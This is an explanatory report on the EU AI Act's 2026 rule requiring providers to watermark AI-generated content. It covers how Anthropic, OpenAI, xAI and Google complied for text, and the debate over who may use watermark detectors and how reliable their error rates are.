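Article 50(2) has applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission had first proposed a longer transition, to 2 February 2027, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, so providers of older systems could not be certain until six days before the August deadline that it would not apply to them. Providers do not have to go back and mark output generated before 2 August.

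A provider that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million could pay at most €60,000. Regulators must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate.

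The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These should include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. National authorities supervise most other systems. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rule can complain.

### What signatories of the EU Code must do

The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the Code as a voluntary way to comply with the Act that adds no new requirements. The Code's first section is for providers and its second is for organisations that use generative AI. The Commission continually updates the list of signatories. One version showed 95 for the first section and 192 for the second, with many organisations on both.

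Signing the Code doesn't prove that a company complies with the law, but regulators will focus on whether a signatory has followed the Code. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and the Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps.

Images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs need both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Text outside a file needs only the watermark. Signatories may also keep records of their output to search for matches, but this can't replace the marks. They may use a different method, even a single one in place of both marks, if they can prove that it works at least as well.

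Text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words, needs no watermark, so a 100-word fake product review written by a chatbot may not have one.

Bontcheva and colleagues chose the 200-token threshold because current methods can mark text of that length with "at least a basic level of reliability", though they don't define "basic". They expect to lower the threshold as methods improve. In tests at 200 tokens, detection rates ranged from 39% for Google's public code to about 80% for OpenAI's textGrain.

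Signatories must provide a way to detect every kind of mark they use. They can publish a specification that others can build on, release software, or run an online service. The public must be able to use the detector for any content they may see.

The Code makes one large exception, which lets signatories restrict the detector for watermarks in text that isn't in a file to verified experts, because its results may be misleading. These experts include regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools, universities and civil society groups. The restriction is meant to end once better detectors become standard, but the Code sets no date.

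The exception is hard to square with the guidelines, under which providers must make detection available to the people who may see the content. The Commission has approved the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on the exception for now, but a court could take a stricter view. (Whether a text detector ought to be public is a separate question from whether the law requires it.)

Signatories must offer detection for free, although one with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests if its detector is expensive to run. It can never charge the expert groups. Each result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and users can ask for a signed copy of the result. Signatories must delete the content after checking it.

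Signatories to the Code can add a classifier but can't use it instead of marking, because Bontcheva and colleagues judged tools that detect AI-generated content without a mark too immature to meet the law's standards. The Code doesn't distinguish between the weak classifiers of 2023 and the much better commercial ones of 2026. But even a very good classifier would not satisfy Article 50(2) alone, because the law also requires a mark.

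A signatory that retires a detector must replace it with one that works at least as well and still recognises older marks. If it stops without a replacement, for example because the company closes, it must hand the detector to the authorities. A signatory therefore can't drop a watermark detector the way OpenAI dropped its classifier in 2023.

**Accuracy.** Signatories must test their tools in realistic conditions, before launch and regularly afterwards. The tests must include both the signatories' own marked content and other content, so they should reveal false positives as well as missed marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories can use their own.

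The Code requires signatories to "test and report" on performance, but it sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require them to publish the results. Regulators can ask for a company's compliance documents and access to its tools, but a teacher who receives a positive result can't, and without the error rates the teacher can't work out how likely that result is to be right.

### The separate duty to label

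Article 50(4) gives a different duty to deployers, the organisations and professionals that use an AI system in their work. They must visibly disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest.

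If an advertising agency uses an image generator to make a fake picture of a celebrity, the generator's provider must put the hidden marks in the file and the agency must add the visible label. Signatories can use a free EU icon based on the letters "AI". Obviously artistic or satirical works need only a more discreet disclosure.

The duty to label text has a wide exception. A newspaper doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote an article if a person reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The article may still carry a watermark, so an outside fact-checker with access to the detector could find out that AI wrote it even if the newspaper doesn't tell its readers.

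The Act doesn't require a student who submits a chatbot's essay to label it, because the student isn't using the system professionally or informing the public. Any duty to disclose comes from the school's rules. The EU has therefore given schools a possible source of evidence without deciding which uses of AI are acceptable.

### How California and China differ

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. An amendment signed in October 2025, AB 853, delayed its start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rule. China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025.

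| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Metadata in files; watermarks encouraged |
| Detector | Required, but signatories may restrict the one for text watermarks | Free and public, for images, audio and video | Not required |
| Visible labels | Deployers label deepfakes and some text | Providers offer users the option | Providers label content that could mislead, including some text |
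| Platforms | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must show provenance data from 2027 | Must check for marks and label posts |

California's rule on detection tools is stricter than the EU Code's about who can use them. A provider may limit access only in response to demonstrable risks to its system's security or integrity, so it can't reserve the tool for experts. But the tool only has to recognise images, audio and video from the provider's own system, so a company could comply in California without marking any of its text.

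The hidden mark must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation, as far as is feasible and reasonable. If a provider licenses its system to another company, the contract must require that company to keep the marking function. If the provider learns that the company has disabled the function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

Each violation costs $5,000 a day, so a violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million. That is a small amount for the largest developers and far below the EU's maximum penalty.

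AB 853 also addresses platforms that remove marks, a problem that the EU left largely to voluntary action. From January 2027, large platforms must look for standard provenance data, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. From the same date, sites that host AI systems for download or use may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks. This rule could cover some of the open image models that Rijsbosch and colleagues found to produce unmarked pictures.

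China's measures rely less on people checking content themselves. Chatbots and writing tools that imitate a human writer must show a label in or next to the text, and files that users download must also carry one. Platforms read the metadata and warn viewers if it shows that a post is AI-generated. If the metadata is missing but the user declares the use of AI, platforms warn that the post may be AI-generated. If they find only other traces of AI, they warn that the post is suspected to be AI-generated.

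A user in China can ask for a copy without the visible label. The provider may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The European Commission takes a different approach to privacy. It wants marks to show how content was made, but not who made it, and its guidelines state that detection should not process information about the creator.

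### Criticism of the European rules

The law firm Paul Weiss observed that the Commission had kept its technical advice very general. The EU Code requires a "high level of reliability" where feasible, but a company cannot tell in advance whether, for example, the 42% detection rate that OpenAI first measured in Romanian would meet that standard.

Bontcheva and colleagues argue that the Code's flexibility keeps it useful as the technology changes, and the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. Changing technology is a good reason not to prescribe one method, but a weaker reason to let companies keep their error rates private, since a duty to publish them would work with any method.

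Slaughter and May, another law firm, asked who is liable when someone removes the marks from a deepfake and spreads it online. The Commission partly answered this in its guidelines the following month. A platform that only distributes the deepfake isn't liable under the AI Act, although the largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act to reduce systemic risks. A provider presumably has a defence if its marks were as robust as feasible, but no court has tested this.

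The firm also pointed out that the Code's first draft tried to impose duties on AI model developers, whereas the final version only encourages them to build in marks. This change follows the wording of Article 50, but it leaves small app makers with the burden that Rijsbosch and colleagues criticised.

Another complaint is that the law came before the technology needed to comply with it. Puccetti's study for the Commission had found that no method for text met all the requirements. *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, noted on the day the transition ended that the EU was still drafting common technical standards for marking and detection. The Commission published its guidelines only 13 days before the August deadline.

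EU law requires AI developers to do only what is feasible, and the Code makes an exception for text under 200 tokens on the same principle. Interoperability remains the clearest gap, because signatories have until six months after the law took effect to connect their watermark detectors. Until then, someone with a suspicious picture may have to try several companies' tools.

The most basic objection is that ordinary people can't read the marks. *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) calls this "Machine-Only Transparency". A friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. Yet European Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen justified the rules by arguing that Europeans have a right to know whether AI made or altered what they see, hear or read (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling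 AI-generated content*, 2026).

The Act requires providers to inform people no later than their first exposure to the content. According to the guidelines, this means the moment when someone uses the detector to verify the content. That is a strained reading of "first exposure", because most people who see a fake picture never think to check it. The alternative would be a visible label on everything an AI system generates or edits, but Meta's experience with its "Made with AI" label suggests that such labels would often mislead people too. The EU relies on deployers to visibly label the most deceptive images, audio and video, but people who make deepfakes for private purposes are exempt and fraudsters will ignore the requirement.

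The Commission's reading works reasonably well for images, because anyone who becomes suspicious can run a check. It works badly for text, because the detector may be open only to approved experts. A reader who wants to verify a suspicious letter then can't run the check and doesn't get the answer the law is meant to provide.

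## How did developers comply with the European rule in 2026, and why did their choices differ?

Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, OpenAI watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and xAI watermarks text from its API everywhere but lets customers turn the watermark off. All three companies cite the EU AI Act as their reason. Google was already watermarking Gemini's text two years before the law applied. Anthropic seems to have taken the legally safest course, which was also the simplest to run, while OpenAI did little more than it thought the law required. Neither company describes its choice that way, so this is partly inference.

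### What each company did

The table covers text only. A blank cell means that no reliable source settles the point.

| Developer | Method | Start | Regions | Older models covered | Can customers switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text | With models launched from 2 August 2026 | Worldwide | Yes, back to Claude Opus 3 | No |
| Google | SynthID-Text | May 2024, in the Gemini app and website | | | |
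| OpenAI: ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain | Announced 5 October 2026, introduced over several weeks | EU only | | |
| OpenAI: API | textGrain | 5 October 2026 | Any country | | Off unless the customer turns it on |
| xAI: API | Pattern in the choice of tokens | 7 November 2026 | Worldwide | Yes, including Grok 4.3 | Yes, for each model |
| Meta | | | | | |
| Mistral | | | | | |

Axios reported Anthropic's plan on 12 August, two days before the company explained how the watermark worked. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) dates the start of marking to 2 August, but Anthropic was still writing about "future" models on 14 August. Anthropic promised that any new model launched from 2 August onward would have a watermark from its first day. By early December, Anthropic listed 19 models with text watermarks, the oldest from 2024. On six of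 the older models, the watermark may be unreliable under some non-default settings.

OpenAI announced its watermark for "eligible" users of ChatGPT and Codex on all plans in the EU, but Rijo noted that the company didn't explain what made a user's output eligible. API customers can turn the watermark on for a whole organisation or a single project, and choose which models it applies to. Customers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service have to ask Microsoft what is covered.

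xAI, now part of SpaceX, adds an invisible watermark to text generated through the Grok API and lets team administrators opt out, according to the company's documentation, SpaceXSI's *Output Watermarking*. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists seven Grok models and explains that an administrator can turn the watermark off for one model and leave it on for the others. The report mentions only the API, so it is unclear whether Grok's consumer app also watermarks its text.

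MacroPolo Archive's *The EU's AI Watermark Mandate Is Here. Now What?* (2026) reports that Meta and Mistral both signed the EU Code. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka wrote that Meta declined to sign, but it may have been thinking of the separate code for general-purpose AI models, which Meta refused to sign in 2025. A signature doesn't show how a company marks text or whether it has started. Meta's researchers developed and published TextSeal, but that doesn't show that Meta uses it in its own chatbot.

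The Next Web complained in mid-August that Google had not released text marking to comply with the European rules. But Gemini's existing watermark may already have met the marking half of the duty, in which case Google had nothing new to announce.

### Why does Anthropic mark text worldwide?

Anthropic says it applies the watermark globally because it doesn't "yet have a durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka found this puzzling. A text watermark works as the model chooses its words and needs no retraining, so a company could in principle turn it on for one user and off for the next. Someone replied that Anthropic can't know whether a text will end up in the EU when Claude writes it.

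OpenAI's launch two months later shows that a company can limit marking by region in its own chatbot, where it has some idea of each user's location. This is harder in an API. Suppose a French bank runs a customer assistant on Claude from a server in Virginia. Anthropic receives a request from the United States, but the person reading the answer is in Lyon. Anthropic also sells Claude through three large cloud services, where it may know even less about the reader. OpenAI doesn't appear to have solved this either, since it leaves the decision to its API customers instead of sorting their requests by region.

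Anthropic's engineering reason is therefore convincing for its API but weaker for its own apps. It also can't explain why Anthropic makes the watermark mandatory. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg states that customers can't turn off Claude's text watermark, whereas OpenAI and xAI both let API customers decide.

Legal caution better explains the lack of a switch. A company may irritate some customers if it marks too much text, but it could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it marks too little. Given those fines, the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka called the global rollout "the more defensible engineering choice, not a generous one".

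Anthropic also signed the EU Code as a provider of both AI models and finished AI systems. Barnes & Thornburg point out that a company that builds a chatbot on Claude and sells it under its own name may legally be the provider. A watermark that is always on helps that company comply. Anthropic says it wants to help customers meet their own obligations, but it hasn't said that this is why they can't turn the watermark off, or that it was worried about fines. The drawback is that a customer in Japan whose text never reaches Europe gets the watermark without needing it.

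The timing also suggests caution. Anthropic treated every model launched from 2 August as immediately subject to the rule and used the transition period only for older models. OpenAI and xAI started in October and November, before the transition period for existing systems ended on 2 December. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT was still an existing system after it received a newer model, but it has not said whether it relied on this argument.

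### Why did OpenAI stop at the EU's borders?

OpenAI said that a regional launch gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", in a passage quoted by the software developer Manton Reece (2026), who thinks text watermarking is largely misguided. OpenAI added that views about the technology's benefits and responsible uses were still developing, which is consistent with the doubts it had expressed in 2024. But wanting to learn doesn't explain why OpenAI chose exactly the area where the law applies, since it could have learned from any group of users.

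OpenAI states no regional limit for its image and audio watermarks, so it can mark content worldwide. It may hold back on marking text because detection is less reliable, because more people want to pass off text as their own, or both.

OpenAI makes the watermark optional in its API, which it says lets customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". This has some legal basis, because Article 50(2) applies to the provider of the finished system, which is often the customer. But defaults differ, so a small company that has never heard of Article 50 would produce unmarked text with OpenAI's API and marked text with xAI's.

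How well EU-only marking works depends on how much of the ChatGPT text being checked comes from the EU. A school in Madrid can expect most of the ChatGPT text its students submit to come from inside the EU. But if a newsroom in Brussels were investigating a propaganda campaign run from another continent, the campaign's ChatGPT text would have no watermark. If 10% of the ChatGPT passages in a collection came from users in the EU, and the detector caught 80% of the watermarked ones, it would find 8% of all the ChatGPT passages, compared with 80% if OpenAI marked text worldwide.

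#### Was OpenAI still worried about losing users?

OpenAI did not cite the risk of losing users in 2026, and that worry should have become weaker. Its 2023 survey asked people how they would react if ChatGPT had a watermark and a rival didn't. By October 2026, Gemini and Claude both watermarked text, so ChatGPT users who disliked watermarks had fewer alternatives without them.

But the same change may have given OpenAI an advantage outside the EU, where ChatGPT's text is unmarked. When xAI announced its watermark, the AI commentator Andrew Curran remarked that only ChatGPT in North America still had no hidden text watermark, according to IT之家. He left out ChatGPT in other regions outside the EU and the many open models that add no watermark. But someone in Toronto who wants unmarked text from a leading chatbot now has a reason to choose ChatGPT. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this,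 or that many people have switched because of it.

A regional launch also lets OpenAI find out whether watermarks drive people away before it decides whether to introduce them elsewhere. That would be one kind of learning from "real-world use", though OpenAI doesn't say it is measuring this effect.

#### Why build textGrain?

OpenAI says it built its own method to get more control over the trade-off between detectability and variety. Being able to strengthen the watermark in languages where it is weaker is also useful under a law that applies equally in Romania and Spain, although OpenAI doesn't give that as a reason.

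OpenAI gave up little by not using Google's method for text, because that method would not by itself have provided the shared detection that SynthID offers for images. Anthropic uses a version of the method, but its key can't identify text from Gemini.

### Do customers or product range explain the differences?

A company that sells mainly to businesses may have a reason to offer a switch, because its customers show AI-edited text to their own clients. But customer type can't explain why OpenAI and xAI offer one in their APIs and Anthropic doesn't, since all three sell the same kind of access. Customer type may explain why OpenAI has separate rules for ChatGPT and its API. People who use ChatGPT directly depend on OpenAI to comply, while businesses often have duties of their own.

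United Nations University points to differences in product range. Gemini produces text, images, audio and video, so Google has to mark all four, while Anthropic has fewer kinds of output to mark. This helps explain how much each company had to build. It may also explain why Claude's text watermark attracted so much attention, since Claude produces mostly text. But product range doesn't explain why one company marks text worldwide and another only in the EU.

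None of these explanations fits every company. For example, xAI marks text in all regions, as Anthropic does, but gives API customers a choice, as OpenAI does. Marking text by default protects customers who do nothing, and letting customers turn it off reduces the risk that others will leave. This looks like a compromise between legal caution and customers' wishes, but the only reason xAI has given is the EU AI Act.

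### Objections to marking text worldwide

Some critics object to any watermark that affects word choice. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argues that a writing tool should not give up any clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. He also complains that Anthropic promised an "imperceptible" watermark before explaining that it would work through Claude's word choice.

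*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises replies from two academics who co-chaired the drafting of the EU Code. Kalina Bontcheva said watermarking reduces quality only in very short texts, which is why the Code doesn't require it below 200 tokens, and Dino Pedreschi agreed. A Commission spokesperson also rejected the idea that the rules make AI writing worse.

Google's test on about 20 million responses supports them on average quality. But no test could meet Gruber's standard, because a test can only show that any loss is too small for it to measure. His objection is also stronger outside the EU, where people bear any loss of quality even though their own governments didn't require a text watermark. California's lawmakers, for example, required hidden marks in images, audio and video but not in text.

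Another objection is that Anthropic marks text that the EU chose to exempt, such as writing that a model has only corrected. The Next Web reports that Ars Technica called this approach "nuke it from orbit". Mike Masnick, at Techdirt, also thinks the approach looks broader than the law requires, but he finds the reasons for it more understandable than some critics suggest. He worries that a watermark reduces many different uses of AI to whether someone used it at all.

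CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, replies that the law neither requires nor forbids a watermark after standard editing. The centre considers it reasonable, at Claude's scale, not to separate text that Claude wrote from text it helped with. The Next Web adds that a grammar check will probably leave no detectable watermark.

That answer works for grammar correction but not for translation, which the law also exempts, because translated text carries a full watermark. Limiting marking to the EU reduces the number of people affected but doesn't solve the problem, since a student in Warsaw who has ChatGPT translate an essay presumably gets a watermark too.

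The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky raised a different concern, about companies retaining data and people losing the right to think without leaving a digital trail. Anthropic says the watermark holds no information about the user or the conversation, so chat logs are a bigger threat to privacy. The Next Web cites Stanford researchers who found that six major American developers all used customers' chats for training by default, which doesn't require a watermark.

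The software trainer John Crickett asked whether a watermark in code could make it harder for programmers to claim copyright if they must show that a person contributed. The watermark could serve as evidence in such a dispute, but this is unlikely because code usually contains too little of it.

Supporters of marking have reasons that also apply outside the EU. The developer Donn Felker pointed out that watermarks help AI companies avoid training models on their own output, which comes from all over the web. Aadit Sheth, of The Narrative Company, argued that readers should be able to tell whether a text reflects a person's thinking. Readers in the EU have the same interest in knowing this when the text was generated elsewhere.

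### How much did the law cause?

The law almost certainly caused OpenAI to start watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2026. OpenAI had left a working prototype unused since 2022, and it then introduced a watermark only in the EU. The main difference between ChatGPT users who get the watermark and those who don't is whether the European rule applies to them.

OpenAI's statements also make it unlikely that better technology was the main cause. In mid-August, OpenAI's support page still described marking every kind of content as a goal, while standards and tools "continue to mature", according to The Next Web. Less than eight weeks later, with two months left in the transition period, OpenAI announced textGrain for the EU while still expressing doubts about the technology.

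The evidence for Anthropic and xAI is less direct, because neither is known to have had an unused text watermark before the law. But both cite the AI Act, and both acted after it applied and before the transition period ended. Anthropic also added watermarks to models as old as Claude Opus 3. A company that wanted only to clean its training data or detect copied models would have had little reason to watermark such an old model.

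The law only partly explains how far each company went. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same duty and the same maximum percentage fine, yet a person in Texas gets watermarked text from Claude and unmarked text from ChatGPT. The law led Anthropic to build a watermark, but Anthropic itself then decided to use it in Texas.

Google announced Gemini's text watermark more than two years before the AI Act's deadline, which is the main evidence that a company could act without a legal duty. Google may have been partly preparing for the law, which the European Parliament had approved two months before the announcement.

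Google's early start probably also made the law more effective. Article 50(2) requires only what is technically feasible, and regulators would have found it harder to insist on text watermarks if no large chatbot had used one. By publishing its method, Google also gave Anthropic something to adapt. Major providers influenced the EU Code too, because its drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with them before setting it, according to Uuk.

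Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it found a reliable way to limit the watermark by region. Continuing to mark text everywhere would probably mean it sees some benefit beyond compliance, while dropping the watermark outside the EU would probably mean the law was its only strong reason for having one.

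## Who should be able to use a detector?

In December 2026, anyone can check an image or a recording for the marks that Google and OpenAI use, but only approved organisations can check text. Developers have good reasons to limit how many texts one person can check and how much detail the detector returns. But those reasons don't justify denying access to someone whose school or employer is using a result against them, or preventing researchers from measuring how often the detectors are wrong.

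### Who can check text now?

OpenAI chooses applicants by what they want to study. It accepts research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, the reliability of detection, or how people understand the results, and its programme excludes all other uses for now. Anthropic instead chooses applicants mainly by profession or type of organisation, and its list includes media, fact-checkers and educational organisations. The table applies each company's published terms to some likely applicants.

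| Who wants to check a text | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers measuring error rates | May apply | May apply |
| A university checking essays for cheating | Outside the stated scope | May apply |
| A fact-checker with a suspicious leaflet | Outside the stated scope | May apply |
| A business checking its own marked output | Outside the stated scope | Some may, if the law requires them to check |
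| A student accused of using AI | No | No |
| Any other reader | No | No |

OpenAI's written terms look narrower than the EU Code's list of experts, which includes journalists, fact-checkers and police. But OpenAI decides case by case, so it may be more generous in practice. It is already working with researchers at Cornell University, ETH Zurich and the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies. OpenAI says the terms are consistent with its obligations and may change as the technology improves.

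Google still offers no public check for text. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August, as Nemecek and colleagues noted, but now says only that it plans to expand access "over time".

Aaronson, who invented the first of these schemes, however, wanted the public to have access to a detector. His design included a service that lets anyone check for the watermark, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. When Anthropic announced its own watermark, Aaronson asked his blog readers not to write comments with Claude and said he hoped to eventually be able to catch those who did. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, EUobserver, 2 December 2026) reported that Aaronson was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

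### Why developers restrict text detectors

Each of the text watermarks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic use needs the same secret key for marking text and for detecting the mark. If a company published its key, anyone could run the detector, but anyone could also mark text that no model had written. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues warn in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* that an attacker could produce so much falsely marked text that nobody could rely on the detector. A false mark could also harm one person, for instance by making a journalist's own article look as if Claude had written it.

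A web page that runs the check on the company's server keeps the key private. Someone who can run unlimited checks may still learn enough to help them imitate or evade the mark, and a detector that returns an exact score reveals more than one that returns only yes or no. But Google and OpenAI accept this risk for images and audio, so security can't be the whole reason for treating text differently.

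Inaccuracy is probably the larger reason. According to Rijo, OpenAI kept its text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Missed watermarks are a bigger problem for text than for images.

A public tool would also make it easy to accuse people casually. Anyone could paste in a colleague's report or a job applicant's letter out of curiosity. Google receives about a million requests a day to check media. If a public text detector received that many unmarked texts a day and had a false-positive rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. At the same rate, approved institutions checking 1,000 unmarked texts a day would get about ten false flags, and their staff should at least know that a flag can be wrong.

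But keeping the watermark detector private doesn't prevent casual accusations, because a suspicious manager can already paste the same letter into a commercial classifier or decide that it sounds like AI.

### What people lose when they can't check

People accused on the basis of a watermark have the strongest case for wider access. When Turnitin flagged the Adelphi student's essay, the parents ran it through two other detectors, and the conflicting results helped the student's case in court. That isn't possible with a watermark, because no other company's detector can look for it. Suppose a school with access to Anthropic's detector gets a positive result on an essay. The student might want to check whether the detector also flags essays they wrote before Claude existed, but only the school can do that.

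Anthropic could fix part of this by using its access terms to require any institution that uses a result against someone to check other samples of that person's writing on request and share the results. This would take little effort and wouldn't make the detector public, but Anthropic would still be the only judge of whether the detector works.

The developer may also have a stake in the result of a test. Fairoze and colleagues describe a court case over whether a company's model generated an inappropriate text. If only that company can test for the watermark, the court has to rely on the defendant's word. They also point out that people may not want to send the developer a private document, such as a medical summary they suspect an AI system wrote.

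Ordinary readers also lose out when access to detectors is restricted. Ball argues that companies meet the EU's promise of clear information only formally, because most people can't access their detectors. A public website would probably help only modestly, since few people use the existing public checks for images. Automatic checks in email programs and browsers could help more, but they would also produce many more false flags.

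### Can outsiders trust the error rates?

A developer can calculate a watermark's false-positive rate in advance, but the result is usually an average over all possible keys. In practice, the developer picks one key and uses it on everything. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, as advertised, but a developer that happened to pick one of the bad keys would have a rate of 10%.

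Dao and colleagues tested how often this happens. They drew 1,000 random keys for each method, set the detectors to a false-positive rate of 1%, and ran them on 12 collections of unmarked text, most with 10,000 passages. They counted a key as bad if it flagged more than 1.5% of a collection. In the worst collection for each method, about 15% of keys were bad for Aaronson's scheme, 14% for Meta's TextSeal and 4.5% for OpenAI's textGrain. This happens partly because human writing is full of common phrases, and a key that happens to favour some of them slightly raises the score of nearly every text.

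Dao and colleagues found a bigger problem with the trained detector for Google's SynthID-Text. No formula gives its false-positive rate, so its operator has to set the threshold using a sample of human writing. When they set it using ordinary web pages, the detector worked well on other pages from the same collection. On computer code, all 1,000 keys were bad, and with the average key the detector flagged more than a third of the unmarked samples. On roughly half of the other collections, almost no key was bad, and on the rest, almost every key was.

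These results don't show that the detectors now in use are this unreliable. Dao and colleagues had to rebuild textGrain's detector from OpenAI's technical report because the real one isn't public, and they could only assume that Google uses the trained version. A company can also test its key on as much human writing as it likes and replace a bad one before launch. But outsiders can't tell whether Google, Anthropic or OpenAI has done so.

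For textGrain, a much stricter threshold would largely solve the problem. Dao and colleagues recommend that a company wanting to promise a false-positive rate of 1% set a nominal rate of one in 40,000, to allow for the chance that it has picked a bad key. None of the keys they tested was bad at that threshold, and their version of textGrain still caught 99.9% of marked passages of 1,000 tokens. An average key would then wrongly flag about 25 of the million texts in the earlier example instead of 10,000. Shorter passages would be harder to catch, and a developer might have to tell users that the public tool works only on long ones. This fix doesn't work for SynthID's trained detector, which has no reliable formula to start from.

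Researchers need permission to run checks in bulk to measure a detector's error rate, so opening the detector to everyone wouldn't be enough. Dao and colleagues used about 10,000 passages of each kind of text to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 1.5%. With a limit of 20 checks a day, one person would need 500 days to check 10,000 passages. Nemecek and colleagues argue that researchers also need the detector's exact scores, to see how it would perform at other thresholds.

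### Tiers, limits and independent operators

A developer can give different people different kinds of access. OpenAI does this for images and audio. Anyone can use its developer checking service up to a default limit, and newsrooms, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators can apply for a higher one. OpenAI does not offer the higher limit for commercial fraud prevention. For text, a developer might give the public a few yes-or-no answers a day and approved researchers bulk checks with scores.

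The drawback of approving users is that somebody has to decide who deserves access. A national newspaper can easily prove that it is a news organisation, but a freelance reporter or a small campaign group may struggle to prove their credentials. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, but its list specifies civil society groups in the EU, so a similar group in Kenya may not qualify. A company also has an awkward choice when a researcher who has criticised its watermark applies.

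Daily limits are cheaper to run and don't require anyone to judge applicants. They make it harder to study the mark through repeated checks, but people can get around them by opening several accounts. They do almost nothing to prevent casual accusations, because accusing a colleague takes only one check. A teacher with 150 essays might also run out of checks before finishing.

An independent operator could avoid the developer's conflict of interest. Each company would give its detector to a trusted body, such as a university consortium or a standards institute, which would decide who could use it and settle disputes. A court could ask this body, rather than the company, whether a text carried the company's watermark. Nemecek and colleagues call for a way to dispute results that doesn't depend on the developer alone, and for accredited auditors who could inspect how companies manage their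 keys. No such body exists yet. It would need funding, and each extra copy of a key would increase the risk of a leak.

### One detector for several companies

Even a public detector is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which company's detector to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each watermark its output with their own key. A person who finds a suspicious post would have to try a hundred detectors. Google's public portal partly solves this for images, video and audio by checking for several companies' marks at once, but no equivalent exists for text. The EU Code requires signatories to link their watermark detectors by February 2027, though they may reserve the text checks for experts.

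A shared text detector would also produce more false positives as it tested for more keys. If the test for each key has a false-positive rate of 1% and the errors are independent, an unmarked passage has about a 4% chance of at least one false flag with four keys, and a 63% chance with a hundred. To keep the overall rate at 1% with a hundred keys, the detector would have to lower the rate for each key to about 0.01%. It would then need passages roughly twice as long to catch the same share of marked text.

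Someone who tries a hundred separate detectors faces the same problem but is less likely to notice it. They may stop at the first positive result and treat it as 99% certain. A shared detector can count how many keys it has tested and raise the threshold accordingly, which is a good reason to prefer one, in addition to convenience. But companies would have to trust whoever ran it, and a fault or security breach could affect all their watermarks at once.

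### Watermarks that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues propose a different kind of watermark, which uses one key for marking and another for detection. The developer keeps the marking key secret and publishes the detection key. It works much like the signature on a Content Credential, except that the signature is hidden in the words:

1. The model writes an opening passage in the usual way.
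2. The server computes a hash of that passage and signs it with the secret key. This produces a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, to which the server adds spare bits for correcting errors.
3. The model continues writing in short blocks, each of which stands for one bit. The server computes a hash of each block that comes out as 0 or 1. If this is not the bit it needs, it generates different words until the bit is right.
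4. To check the text, anyone can recover the bits from the blocks and use the public key to test whether the signature matches the opening passage.

When the model has no real choice of words, a block may end up with the wrong bit. The spare bits let the detector correct a limited number of these errors.

This design removes several reasons for keeping a detector private. The public key doesn't let anyone mark text, so publishing it doesn't make false attribution easier. False positives should practically never happen, because an unmarked text would have to contain a valid signature by chance. People can also run the check on their own computers, so they don't have to show the developer a private document or trust the developer's answer. An accused student could repeat a school's test and get the same result.

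The main drawback is that the mark needs a lot of unaltered text. Suppose the signature and spare bits total 400 bits, and each bit needs a block of five tokens. The mark would then need 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 English words, not counting the opening passage. A typical 1,000-word student essay would be too short. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection only if a long enough stretch of text survives intact, whereas an ordinary watermark detector can add up weak evidence from whatever words remain. A developer might put both kinds of mark in long documents, but the two would have to share the same limited choice of words.

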